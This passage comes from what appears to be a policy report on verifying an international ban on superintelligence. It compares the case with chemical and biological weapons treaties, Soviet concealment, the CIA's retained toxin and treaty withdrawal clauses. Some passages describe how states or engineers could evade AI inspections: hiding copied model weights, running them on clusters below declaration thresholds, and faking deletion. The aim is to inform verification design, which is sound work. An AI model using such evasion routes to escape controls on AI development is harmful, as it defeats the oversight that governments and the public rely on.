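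Russia denies responsibility for both poisonings. It says it destroyed all its chemical weapons and has suggested that Western countries could have made the agent. It also proposed a joint investigation of the Salisbury attack, but the OPCW's council voted against it. Chemical analysis can identify a poison but not who ordered its use, so the case against Russia also depends on travel records, camera footage and intelligence. That evidence is strong for Salisbury. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain calls Russia the gravest threat to the convention and accuses its army of using riot-control agents in Ukraine, which the convention forbids in warfare. Russia denies that accusation too.

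Britain asked the OPCW to test samples after the Salisbury poisoning but did not request a challenge inspection, probably because a perfume bottle of nerve agent could have come from any small laboratory in a very large country. The convention's inspectors can watch an army destroy 40,000 tonnes of chemicals, but they have little chance of finding a few grams that an intelligence service has kept.

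### Counting chips

Both treaties worked best on large, countable objects, and the nearest equivalent in AI is the chip. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the draft treaty, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories in the world make the central component of all advanced AI chips. Resident inspectors could record everything that left those factories, much as the Americans did at Votkinsk. Scher is less sure about tracking chips already in use, because small data centres are much harder to find than large ones.

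The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, as Baker points out. Armed forces might object to declaring the locations of their data centres, but that would be a smaller concession. The Chemical Weapons Convention also offers a model for covering companies and armies under one treaty, since it binds militaries and the OPCW's 2027 budget provides for 241 inspections of the civilian chemical industry.

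Inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing by counting them, so they would need some version of managed access for computers. Scher describes one method, in which the chips are divided into small groups and the amount of data that can pass between groups is restricted. Chips training a large model together must exchange a lot of data at every step, while chips running a finished model exchange much less, so the restriction would hinder training but not ordinary use. Another method is for the owner to record its computations and for inspectors to repeat a small sample elsewhere to check the record.

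An intelligence agency would probably prefer the slow connections, because inspectors could check the cables without reading any of its data, whereas they would need some of its code and data to repeat a computation. But engineers are getting better at training models over slow connections, and Scher regards all these methods as early-stage research. The built-in chip checks that Baker hopes for would have to withstand tampering by a state that owned the chips and had years to work on them.

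### What inspectors could not count

Cutting up an SS-20 missile, which weighed about 37 tonnes, reduced the stockpile by one. Deleting a trained AI model may not eliminate it, because the model is a file that can be copied. The weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up roughly 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A military could delete a model in front of foreign inspectors while keeping an identical copy elsewhere, and the inspectors could not tell from watching the deletion. The hidden copy would need chips to run on, but not necessarily many. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for a model of that size, and the draft by Scher and colleagues requires states to declare only clusters of more than 16.

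Research is even harder to detect. The buried barrels that the OPCW sampled in Syria still held traces of their contents long afterward, but a team that finds a more efficient way to train AI may leave only notes and its members' memories. Scher concedes that the draft treaty's limits on research look difficult to verify.

Inspections would be easier if governments banned superintelligence before anyone had built it, because inspectors could concentrate on the chips needed to train it instead of searching for a finished system. If the ban came afterwards, they would have to look for hidden copies, which an officer could make in minutes. Chemical weapons inspectors faced a similar problem in Syria, where they could not confirm that the government had declared its whole stockpile.

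## The Soviet biological weapons programme under a treaty that banned it

On 10 April 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. The treaty fully covered the military but gave nobody the right to check compliance. Soviet leaders had secretly ordered a larger programme to develop these weapons the year before, and they went ahead with it after signing. This is the clearest case of a state accepting a ban while its armed forces expanded the banned work.

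### What the convention forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect on 26 March 1975, banned the development of biological weapons. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, it supplements the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had banned only their use. *Russia Biological Overview*, by the American non-profit NTI, explains that the Soviet government read the protocol as a promise not to use such weapons first. Before the convention, Moscow therefore considered itself free to develop them, and its army had done so since the 1920s.

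Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain germs or toxins of types or in amounts that have no peaceful or protective justification. The article also bans equipment for delivering them as weapons. Article II requires parties to destroy what they have or divert it to peaceful purposes. Neither article exempts armed forces or intelligence services. The convention does not mention research and, unlike the later chemical weapons treaty, sets no limit on the amount a country may keep for defensive work, such as developing vaccines.

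The convention provides for no inspections. Parties are supposed to declare their relevant laboratories and any past weapons programme each year, but this political commitment is not legally binding. A government that suspects another may complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Moscow had long refused to admit foreign inspectors, and Western governments accepted a treaty without them partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value. President Nixon had already renounced such weapons for the United States in 1969.

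### A civilian organisation with a military purpose

The history of the programme comes mostly from scientists who worked in its civilian part. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a top-secret 1971 edict that gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. Biopreparat was publicly a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines, but it also secretly did research and development for the Defence Ministry. A Federation of American Scientists account describes some forty facilities whose staff divided their time about evenly between new weapons and cures or antidotes. The cover story was harder to disprove because it was partly true.

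The same account estimates that the whole programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 military and civilian laboratories, plus about 10,000 in the Defence Ministry's own laboratories. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants that worked under civilian cover. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes the military part as larger and more important than Biopreparat. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 10,000, but outsiders have never been able to count the military staff.

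Very few Soviet officials knew about the programme. It had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because, as Zilinskas points out, nuclear weapons were legal. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader until 1982, disliked military questions and left most of them to the Defence Ministry. The ministry's General Staff directed the work, although probably only a few of its members knew of it at first. Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the armed forces planned to use the weapons. Soviet diplomats negotiating with foreign governments might therefore have sincerely believed that their country was complying with the treaty.

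### Why the programme grew

The documents on the decision remain secret, so its motives are partly guesswork. Zilinskas holds a scientist and a general largely responsible. The scientist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, was a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. He feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West in genetic engineering, and he seems to have decided that the armed forces were the best source of the money needed to catch up. According to colleagues, he said that party leaders would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one new weapon.

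General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the weapons programme, faced opposition from some officers, who thought that biological weapons had achieved little and that a country with so many nuclear weapons didn't need them. Genetic engineering gave him a reason to continue the programme. He could also argue that the Americans would surely use it themselves.

If this reconstruction is right, the Soviet programme expanded partly because scientists wanted money for their field and military officials wanted to preserve their directorate, not only because Soviet leaders felt threatened. A ban on superintelligence could similarly give AI researchers a motive to present expensive projects as national defence, particularly if it closed company laboratories but left defence budgets alone.

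### The belief that the Americans were cheating

The United States destroyed its biological weapons between 1970 and 1972 and let American and foreign reporters watch. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four through former weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories. He later complained that the visit was superficial.

Former Soviet weapons scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg that they all had to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The officers said that the United States was still working on biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some scientists found this a crude appeal to patriotism, but others may have believed it. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known that the Americans had stopped, because they saw the raw reports. These officials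 did not necessarily pass this on, and Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help generals win funds.

The Soviets argued that the American government had closed its biological weapons laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies, a suspicion that no visit could disprove. China could likewise argue that the American government had moved banned AI work to contractors, even if Washington opened every National Security Agency data centre to inspectors.

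American intelligence made matters worse with a deception operation in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether the deception had backfired. The title refers to Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 book on the programme, quotes their description of the deception as "a horrendous mistake". But they say only that it may have reinforced a belief Soviet officials already held, and so given the programme some impetus. The dates support their caution, since the army had worked on biological weapons for about forty years before the deception. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov would also have wanted more money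 without the American deception. The false reports might still have helped Smirnov defeat the officers who wanted to stop.

There is also some evidence that fear was not the main motive. In 1971 Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo that communists would have to "string along with the capitalists for a while" to get their credit and technology, while continuing large military programmes. But Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not determine why the Soviet Union wanted these weapons or whom it meant to use them against.

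Inspections in both the Soviet Union and the United States might have reassured Soviet officials who sincerely feared American cheating, but only the risk of getting caught could have stopped those who wanted the weapons anyway.

### Sverdlovsk and the first defector

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat, but Western governments suspected an accident at a military biological facility just upwind of the affected neighbourhood. American and Russian scientists later mapped the cases and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

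In a 1984 report, quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, the United States formally accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive biological programme. The accusation had little effect. The Soviet government continued to blame the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat, and the Americans had no right to visit the site. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge that American intelligence on the programme was meagre and often dubious in the 1970s and improved only modestly in the 1980s.

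The breakthrough came in late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the scale of the programme. By then, the convention had been in force for more than 14 years.

Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, used internal Soviet documents to reconstruct what happened next. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a proposal to tell the West that it was investigating the Sverdlovsk outbreak and to exchange some information with the Americans. Five days later Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected. He denied that there had been an accident at the military site and argued that an exchange would contradict every Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day. The deputy foreign minister had sent the draft to only 15 people,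 but two officials on the Communist Party's central staff complained that he had no right to disclose information about such weapons.

In May the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the defence industry, wrote to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, about the programme. Hoffman finds the letter so selective that he concludes Soviet officials were lying to foreigners, to one another and even to the president. It isn't clear how much Gorbachev knew before then, but he had asked for the letter himself, so at least from that point he could have demanded a better answer.

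Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze knew about the concealment. On 1 August 1990 he used talking points drafted in Zaikov's office to tell his American counterpart, James Baker, "We have no biological weapons." After long negotiations, American and British experts visited parts of the complex for the first time in January 1991. They left more suspicious, but the Soviet government still admitted nothing.

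### Yeltsin's order

Boris Yeltsin, who became president of independent Russia when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. In January 1992 he reportedly told the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, that the people running the programme were fanatics who would not stop voluntarily. On 11 April he confirmed that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. In May he conceded that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Another senior weapons scientist defected that year and gave Western governments further details.

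In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed that Western teams could visit civilian biological sites in Russia and that Russian teams could visit American and British ones. They were to work out separate rules for military sites. Several civilian visits took place over the next two years, but the governments never agreed on the military visits, and the process gradually stopped. At the end of the 1990s The American Prospect reported that at least three Defence Ministry laboratories were still closed to the West. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found them still closed in 2012.

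The main evidence that the military resisted Yeltsin's order is that its laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. Russia's incomplete 1992 declaration of the Soviet programme also suggests resistance. Yeltsin weakened the order himself by putting Anatoly Kuntsevich, a general from the chemical weapons establishment, in charge of the committee responsible for carrying it out. He dismissed Kuntsevich in 1994. Yeltsin needed the army, which had shelled the parliament building for him in October 1993, so he had little reason to confront his generals over a few laboratories.

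None of this proves that weapons work continued inside the three laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas think Russia may have kept parts of an offensive programme. They add that the situation may be better than people fear, because no outsider knows what the laboratories have done since 1992.

This may have begun as military disobedience, but it later became government policy. Russia made it a crime to disclose information about the old programme. According to Zilinskas, high-level officials under Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, have claimed that the Soviet programme was purely defensive and broke no law. If an agency resists a president's order until he leaves office, his successor may not want it carried out.

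### Accusations and denials since then

The State Department (2025) assesses that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme and violates Articles I and II of the convention. In its view, Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. Russia has never mentioned its Defence Ministry sites in its annual declarations, which have always reported "nothing new to declare" about biodefence research. Expensive renovation continued in 2024 at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists had worked on weapons.

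The State Department published its conclusions but not the intelligence behind them. The construction is visible from space, but a country may lawfully build a secure laboratory to protect its troops. In NTI's *Risky Business*, the site's commander describes it as the backbone of Russia's biological defences. The construction alone therefore does little to show whether the site's purpose is lawful, but it is hard to reconcile with a declaration that there is nothing new.

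Russia denies the charge. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova dismissed the accusations in an earlier American compliance report as false and the report itself as "information noise", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, in turn alleged that the United States and its allies were violating the convention through more than 300 laboratories around the world. He offered no documented proof, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026).

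The convention's complaint procedure has not helped. In November 2022 the UN Security Council rejected a Russian proposal to investigate American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, according to Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*. That March, the UN had said it had no information that the United States or Ukraine had broken the convention. If the United States brought its own case against Russia, Russia could veto an investigation.

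The facts of even a single death can be hard to establish. In October 2026 the United States warned Russia that it had a duty to disclose more about the death of a worker from a plague research centre in Siberia, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The United States based its complaint on Russia's international health obligations and did not allege a breach of the convention.

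### Would inspections have made the difference?

Critics of arms control conclude that a ban without inspection restrains only the states that intend to comply. The United States gave up its biological weapons while the Soviet Union built more, and for over a decade the convention did nothing to stop it. Signing even helped the Soviet Union, because it could cite its signature whenever anyone questioned its compliance.

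Defenders reply that the fault lay in the convention's design, and that most parties have obeyed it. The State Department assesses that two of the 189 parties, Russia and North Korea, are violating it, and raises concerns about two more, China and Iran. But most of the others never had a programme to give up, and two important countries that did, the United States and Britain, abandoned theirs before the convention existed. The convention therefore deserves only modest credit for stopping programmes, although it may have discouraged some governments from starting them.

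The argument about design is stronger. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had the right to go almost anywhere. They traced large imports of the nutrients that laboratories use to grow bacteria and asked what had happened to them. Iraq had no good answer, and in 1995 it admitted it had made biological weapons. Inspectors with similar powers might have been suspicious that Biopreparat's plants had far more capacity than the Soviet Union needed for vaccines. However, Iraq accepted those inspectors only because it had lost a war.

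The January 1991 visits to the Soviet Union suggest a less hopeful answer. The visitors knew roughly what to look for because they already had Pasechnik's account, yet they left with suspicions and no admission. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant use much of the same equipment, and the hosts had time to prepare. Routine inspections of declared civilian sites would also have missed the Defence Ministry's laboratories, which the Soviet Union would have been unlikely to declare.

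Governments tried to fill the gap by negotiating an inspection system from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft because it thought inspectors would fail to catch cheats and might expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets. In December 2022 the parties set up a working group on compliance and verification. The United States welcomed the group in *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, published by EIN Presswire. By April 2026 the convention still had no binding way to verify compliance.

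Inspectors enforcing a ban on superintelligence could ask governments to account for their advanced chips, as inspectors asked Iraq to account for its bacterial nutrients. They should have a better chance of getting an answer, because chips should be easier to trace. But they might have much less time to find a violation. The United States could live with a hidden Soviet programme for 14 years because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack.

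Defectors might still be the best source, because they know what happens inside buildings that inspectors cannot enter. Pasechnik defected during a work trip to France. The draft by Scher and colleagues promises whistleblowers asylum, but this would be of little use to an AI engineer whose government did not let him travel.

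## The CIA's retention of toxins after a presidential order to destroy them

While the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, the United States was destroying nearly all of its own biological weapons. In February 1970, a chemist at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and two colleagues kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin that President Nixon had ordered destroyed. The agency's leaders did not find out until May 1975.

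Most of the evidence comes from a Senate committee, chaired by Frank Church of Idaho, that investigated the intelligence agencies. The Church Committee's *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976) contains the testimony from its first public hearings, held on 16 to 18 September 1975. The witnesses spoke under oath, but they were recalling events from more than five years earlier with few documents to help them, and several had reputations to protect.

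### What Nixon ordered

From 1952 the CIA paid a unit at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory in Maryland, to develop and store poisons for secret operations. The project, called MKNAOMI, cost about $3 million over 18 years. One early aim was a suicide device that worked faster than cyanide. Gary Powers carried one, a tiny drill bit coated with shellfish toxin, when the Soviet Union shot down his U-2 spy plane in May 1960. The project also produced weapons, including a silent electric pistol that fired poisoned darts about 100 metres. Only two or three CIA officers at a time were cleared to know about the project.

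On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and asked the Defense Department how to dispose of the stocks. This left some doubt about whether the renunciation covered toxins, which are poisons that living things make but are not themselves alive. After an interagency study, Nixon announced on 14 February 1970 that the United States would also destroy its toxin weapons and any toxin stocks it did not need for defensive research. A secret memorandum of 20 February informed senior officials, including the director of the CIA, of the policy, which covered toxins made by either biological processes or chemical synthesis.

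### The memorandum of 16 February

Nathan Gordon, who ran the chemistry branch of the CIA's Technical Services Division, learned of both announcements from the newspapers. He asked for copies of the press releases and went to see the head of his division, Sidney Gottlieb. They agreed to consider what to do with the CIA's stock at Fort Detrick, which included about a dozen biological agents and toxins.

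Gordon then drafted a memorandum, dated 16 February 1970, from Thomas Karamessines, who ran covert operations, to the CIA's director, Richard Helms. Gordon noted that the president's orders now included toxins and that the CIA's stock was not listed in Fort Detrick's inventory. If Helms wanted to "continue this special capability", a private research centre in Baltimore would store the materials for up to $75,000 a year. Soviet officials suspected this kind of transfer, although Gordon proposed it for only one stockpile.

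The memorandum survives only as an unsigned carbon copy. Helms and Karamessines testified that they had never seen it. According to Gordon, Gottlieb decided within days not to send it and to end the project instead.

### From Fort Detrick to the storeroom

Gordon went to Fort Detrick and told the Army that it could do what it liked with the CIA's materials. Some days later, he testified, the Army's project officer, Charles Senseney, telephoned to ask whether the CIA wanted its five grams of shellfish toxin before the Army listed them for destruction. Gordon discussed the offer with his own project officer and a scientific consultant, and they accepted. The toxin was delivered by hand to a CIA building in Washington, where they put it in a freezer in a locked vault without telling any of their superiors.

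William Colby, the CIA's director in 1975, gave a different account, in which the branch chief moved the toxin before being told to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's stock. Colby said the chief then passed on the instruction but left out the toxin he already had. This would make the concealment more deliberate. Two sheets of paper found with the toxin are dated 18 February, about a day before Gordon thought Gottlieb had decided to end the project. The date fits Colby's version slightly better, although somebody at Fort Detrick could have written the sheets before the transfer.

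The quantities also do not match. Gordon expected 5 grams, but the vault contained about 11. Inventories from February 1970 list 5.2 grams for the CIA and 2.8 grams for the Army, which leaves about 3 grams unexplained. The CIA already had half a gram in its own laboratory, and labels on the cans pointed to two Public Health Service laboratories, so some of the toxin may never have appeared on either list. If the Army's share was also in the vault, somebody at Fort Detrick had evaded the president's order too. The vault also held cobra venom, 8 milligrams according to Colby's written statement. He once said 11 milligrams when speaking, probably by mistake.

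Eleven grams of the toxin would fill about two teaspoons. A CIA official estimated that this amount could kill at least 14,000 people if swallowed, and far more if delivered with the agency's dart equipment. Church had been told that it was about a third of all the shellfish toxin ever produced.

### What happened to the order

On the second day of the hearings, Helms told the Church Committee (1975) that Nixon's order "certainly" applied to the CIA, and that he and Karamessines had agreed to end the programme. They gave the instruction orally, through Gottlieb. Karamessines said he had also expected Gottlieb to return any materials in the CIA's own buildings to Fort Detrick for destruction, and that Gottlieb later reported having carried out the instructions.

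Gordon testified that nobody had ever told him the director wanted the CIA's stock destroyed. He said that if he had received an order to search for such agents, he would have been "a darned fool" not to look in the vault.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Gordon knew that Gottlieb had ended the project and told the Army so. He denied receiving a further instruction to find and destroy whatever the CIA itself held. Helms could have given a clear order that reached Gordon, two levels down, only as an instruction to close an account at Fort Detrick. Gottlieb could have explained what he told Gordon, but he did not testify at these hearings.

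Nobody checked that the toxins had been destroyed. Helms said he trusted Karamessines and Gottlieb so completely that their agreement was "as good as writing it in letters of blood". When Church asked who had told him that the toxins were gone, Helms answered that he had read it in the newspapers, "in addition to everything else". Gordon had also relied on newspapers to learn what the president had ordered. The secret memorandum of 20 February would have removed much of his doubt, but Helms thought that, because of its classification, it had probably gone no further than Karamessines.

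Secrecy had weakened the order before it reached the CIA. Helms did not recall telling Nixon or his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, about the agency's biological weapons, and he thought it would have been unusual to tell the group that studied the policy. The group therefore had no particular reason to ask how the order would apply to a CIA vault. The Defense Department later sent detailed instructions to its own officials but apparently not to the CIA. The Army destroyed its stocks at Fort Detrick and, according to one senator, repeated the process three or four times, partly to impress foreign governments. The CIA's poison had already been moved out of the building, so the Army's work did not affect it.

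### Gordon's reasons

Gordon gave two reasons why he thought he could lawfully keep the toxin. He argued that Nixon had addressed the order to the Defense Department and its "military programs", and that the CIA was not a military organisation. He also argued that shellfish toxin was a chemical, and that the order covered only biological agents.

The second argument is very weak. The February announcement described toxins as chemical substances and included those made by chemical synthesis. In his own memorandum, Gordon had also treated the toxin as something the president had ordered destroyed. The argument about the Defense Department is better, since the press releases refer to military programmes and Nixon had asked that department to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. But if Gordon had thought that the CIA was exempt, he would have had little reason to ask Helms whether to keep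 its stock. When one senator asked him why he had not referred such a difficult decision to his superiors, he had no good answer.

More likely, the scientists did not want to lose the toxin. Producing it was slow and expensive, and Fort Detrick was not going to make any more. Sayre Stevens, who led the CIA's internal investigation, said the people involved "simply could not bear to have it destroyed". They were right that it had scientific value, as medical researchers asked Colby to save it for them after the stockpile was discovered. But the CIA did no research on the toxin in the five years it kept it. Gordon also thought the agency might one day want more suicide pills or have another use for the poison.

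### The discovery

The toxin was discovered because Colby kept asking his staff to report anything questionable in the agency's past. In late April 1975 an officer mentioned the link with Fort Detrick, and Stevens began to investigate. At first, people who should have known about the project played it down, and he did not pursue it as hard as he might have. The CIA's inspector general had written about the capability in 1963, so the agency had a warning in its files. On 20 May searchers found the toxin in the vault, which measured about 8 feet by 10.

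About 15 people had access to the vault over the years. The Church Committee established through questioning that Gordon had never inventoried it. The officer who had managed the project in 1970 still worked for the agency and said he could not remember how the toxin had got there. Colby told the senators that at least one of the people responsible was still on the staff and that he had not yet disciplined anyone.

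### An exception or a pattern

Helms regarded the affair as an exception, one of the few times he had known an order to be disobeyed in 25 years at the agency. Colby agreed that discipline was generally tight and blamed a middle-ranking officer for a wrong decision. But Helms's experience is weak evidence that such cases were rare, because he could count only the cases he had heard about, and he had not heard about this one for five years.

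Church said the committee had met the same difficulty "again and again" while investigating CIA plots to assassinate foreign leaders: senior officials denied giving an order, junior ones believed they had authority, and few documents could settle the matter. Senator Walter Mondale thought lower-level employees had deliberately kept the toxin. Senator Robert Morgan replied that it was just as reasonable to conclude that Gordon had never received the order and would have obeyed it if he had.

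Helms and Church could both be right. Outright disobedience may have been uncommon in the CIA, but oral orders and missing records often made it impossible to tell disobedience from misunderstanding. Colby first suggested that some of the MKNAOMI records had been destroyed, but later corrected this. The CIA had destroyed files on its drug experiments in January 1973, but he knew of no evidence that it had destroyed those on MKNAOMI. The officers on that project had written very little down.

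For a ban on superintelligence, how the order was given matters more than how many people disobeyed it. Foreign governments would want proof that an intelligence agency had stopped its work, and a director who had given the order only orally could not supply any. Helms conceded that, knowing what he knew by 1975, he would have put the order in writing. Even a written order might not have been enough, because he also said that, being neither a chemist nor a biologist, he could not have drafted one that covered all the distinctions Gordon had raised. A director who does not understand AI training would have the same trouble with an engineer who insisted that a particular model fell outside the ban.

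### Whether the toxin broke a treaty

For nearly all of the five years that the CIA kept the poison after Nixon's order, its scientists were breaking that order but not a treaty in force. In 1970 the only US commitment was Nixon's own. The United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it took effect for the country on 26 March 1975, eight weeks before the search of the vault. Church was therefore wrong to say in his opening statement that the CIA had kept the poison for five years after the United States made an international commitment not to.

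Even in May 1975 it was not entirely clear whether the United States was in breach of the convention. The CIA had no peaceful or protective justification for keeping 11 grams, but the parties had nine months, until late December, to get rid of their stocks. The discovery came early enough for the government to meet that deadline. If nobody had spoken up, the United States would have been in breach by the end of the year without the president or the director of the CIA knowing, because a state is responsible for what its officials do even when they disobey instructions.

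### Keeping a model instead of a poison

Gordon and his colleagues needed only a freezer and a key to keep the toxins. They could not have kept a large AI training run going in the same way, because it needs thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and a staff who would have to be given some explanation of the work. A director could stop the run by cutting off its money and power, even if a branch chief disagreed.

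A finished model is much more like the toxin, since it is expensive to make and cheap to keep. An engineer could copy it and leave the original in place, so a later inventory would show nothing missing. Engineers who had spent years on a system might be as reluctant to delete it as the chemists were to destroy the toxin, particularly if they thought a rival might build one. They could also tell themselves they were saving it for safety research.

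Nobody at the CIA did anything with the toxin, so the affair is not evidence that a small group would continue forbidden research. It is also a weak example of resistance by a whole institution, because the CIA's leaders agreed with Nixon, gave an order and assumed that it had been followed. The Russian military's response to President Yeltsin's 1992 order is a closer parallel for that kind of resistance.

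A better order would have named the CIA as well as the Defense Department, and covered materials in every building and with every contractor. It would also have required each custodian to search and sign a statement, and someone from outside the branch to check. A signed statement would not have stopped a determined liar, but it would have made it much harder for Gordon to say that nobody had told him. A similar order for AI would also have to cover copies, backups and partly trained versions.

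### The oversight that followed

Congress had begun to tighten its control before the toxin came to light. A law of December 1974 required the president to approve covert operations abroad and report them to six congressional committees. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did the same in 1977. In 1976 President Ford set up an Intelligence Oversight Board and required the agencies' inspectors general and lawyers to report questionable activities to it. Since 1980 the law has required intelligence agencies to keep the two committees informed of their activities, including illegal ones. In 1989 Congress gave the CIA an inspector general whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and in 1998 it gave intelligence staff a legal way to take urgent complaints to the committees.

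Most of these measures would not have found the toxin by themselves. If a committee had questioned Helms in 1972, he would have said in good faith that the Army had destroyed the CIA's stock. Reviewing the budget would not have helped either, because the $75,000 a year for Fort Detrick had stopped and keeping a few bottles in a freezer cost almost nothing. The protected route for complaints works only if somebody wants to complain, and the three people who made the decision all agreed with it.

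The inspector general would have had the best chance of finding the toxin. An inspector who knew of the 1963 report could have asked in 1970 for a list of everything the CIA had stored at Fort Detrick, compared it with the Army's destruction records and noticed that the shellfish toxin was missing from them. He could then have searched the vault in an afternoon. Searching for a copied AI model would take much longer, because an intelligence agency has a very large number of drives, many encrypted, and the file could be on any of them under another name.

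## Withdrawal clauses and how states have used them

Most arms treaties let a party leave after a few months' notice, so a government that no longer wants to obey a ban can withdraw instead of cheating. Withdrawal could undo even a ban that covered every agency and was fully obeyed.

### The supreme-interests clause

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 contained an exit clause that later arms treaties copied with small changes. The European Society of International Law's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* quotes the version in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets a party withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its country's supreme interests. The party must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and identify the events.

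The words "it decides" leave the judgement to the state that wants to withdraw. The legal scholar Helfer (2012) observes in *Terminating Treaties* that arms control agreements are unusual in requiring a reason for withdrawal, but that they generally let the withdrawing state judge whether its reason is good enough. Other governments could still argue, according to Just Security's *How International Law Could Help Preserve Nonproliferation in East Asia*, that customary law requires good faith, and that the duty to report to the Security Council implies that the council may assess the explanation. But the American Society of International Law's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* points out that the NPT has no procedure for deciding whether a party acted in good faith. The council could impose sanctions on a state whose withdrawal threatened peace, though not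 on the United States or China, which can veto them.

The notice period restricts a leaving state more than the duty to give reasons does. The state remains bound until the period ends, and after leaving it is still responsible for any earlier breach.

| Treaty | Notice | Must the state explain? |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 3 months | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | Yes |
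| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | Yes |
| Landmine convention (1997) | 6 months, longer if the state is at war | Yes, in full |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months, longer if the state is at war | Yes |

Leaving a treaty that has no exit clause is harder. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state may not withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. While the International Law Commission was working on this rule, its member Humphrey Waldock listed disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely. The convention's drafters did not adopt his list, but a government would still struggle to show that a ban on superintelligence implied a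 right to withdraw. It might argue instead that circumstances had changed fundamentally, which Article 62 accepts as grounds for withdrawal in rare cases. Finke thinks the most likely such case would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

### Why states want a way out

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied a random sample of 142 agreements registered with the United Nations. Helfer reports that they found exit clauses in 60% of the agreements, including nearly all the human rights agreements but fewer than half of the security agreements. Most of the treaties in the sample were between two countries, which may have influenced the figures. An older survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 found exit clauses in almost 90%. Governments sometimes accept security agreements without an exit clause, but every treaty in the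 table has one.

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), which draws on Koremenos and Nau, explains that a state joins a treaty more readily if an exit clause lets it leave when circumstances change or other members go. A long notice period also protects the state, because other members can't leave suddenly to take advantage of those that stay. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, likewise argues that states that fear uncertain outcomes usually keep the option to renegotiate, escape or withdraw. Few treaties would involve as much uncertainty as a ban on superintelligence, so governments would probably insist on an exit clause.

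States seldom use their right to withdraw from treaties. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, but they involved only 191 of 5,416 multilateral agreements, or 3.5%. That share is a poor guide to whether states would withdraw from a treaty banning something that might decide a war.

### North Korea's one-day notice

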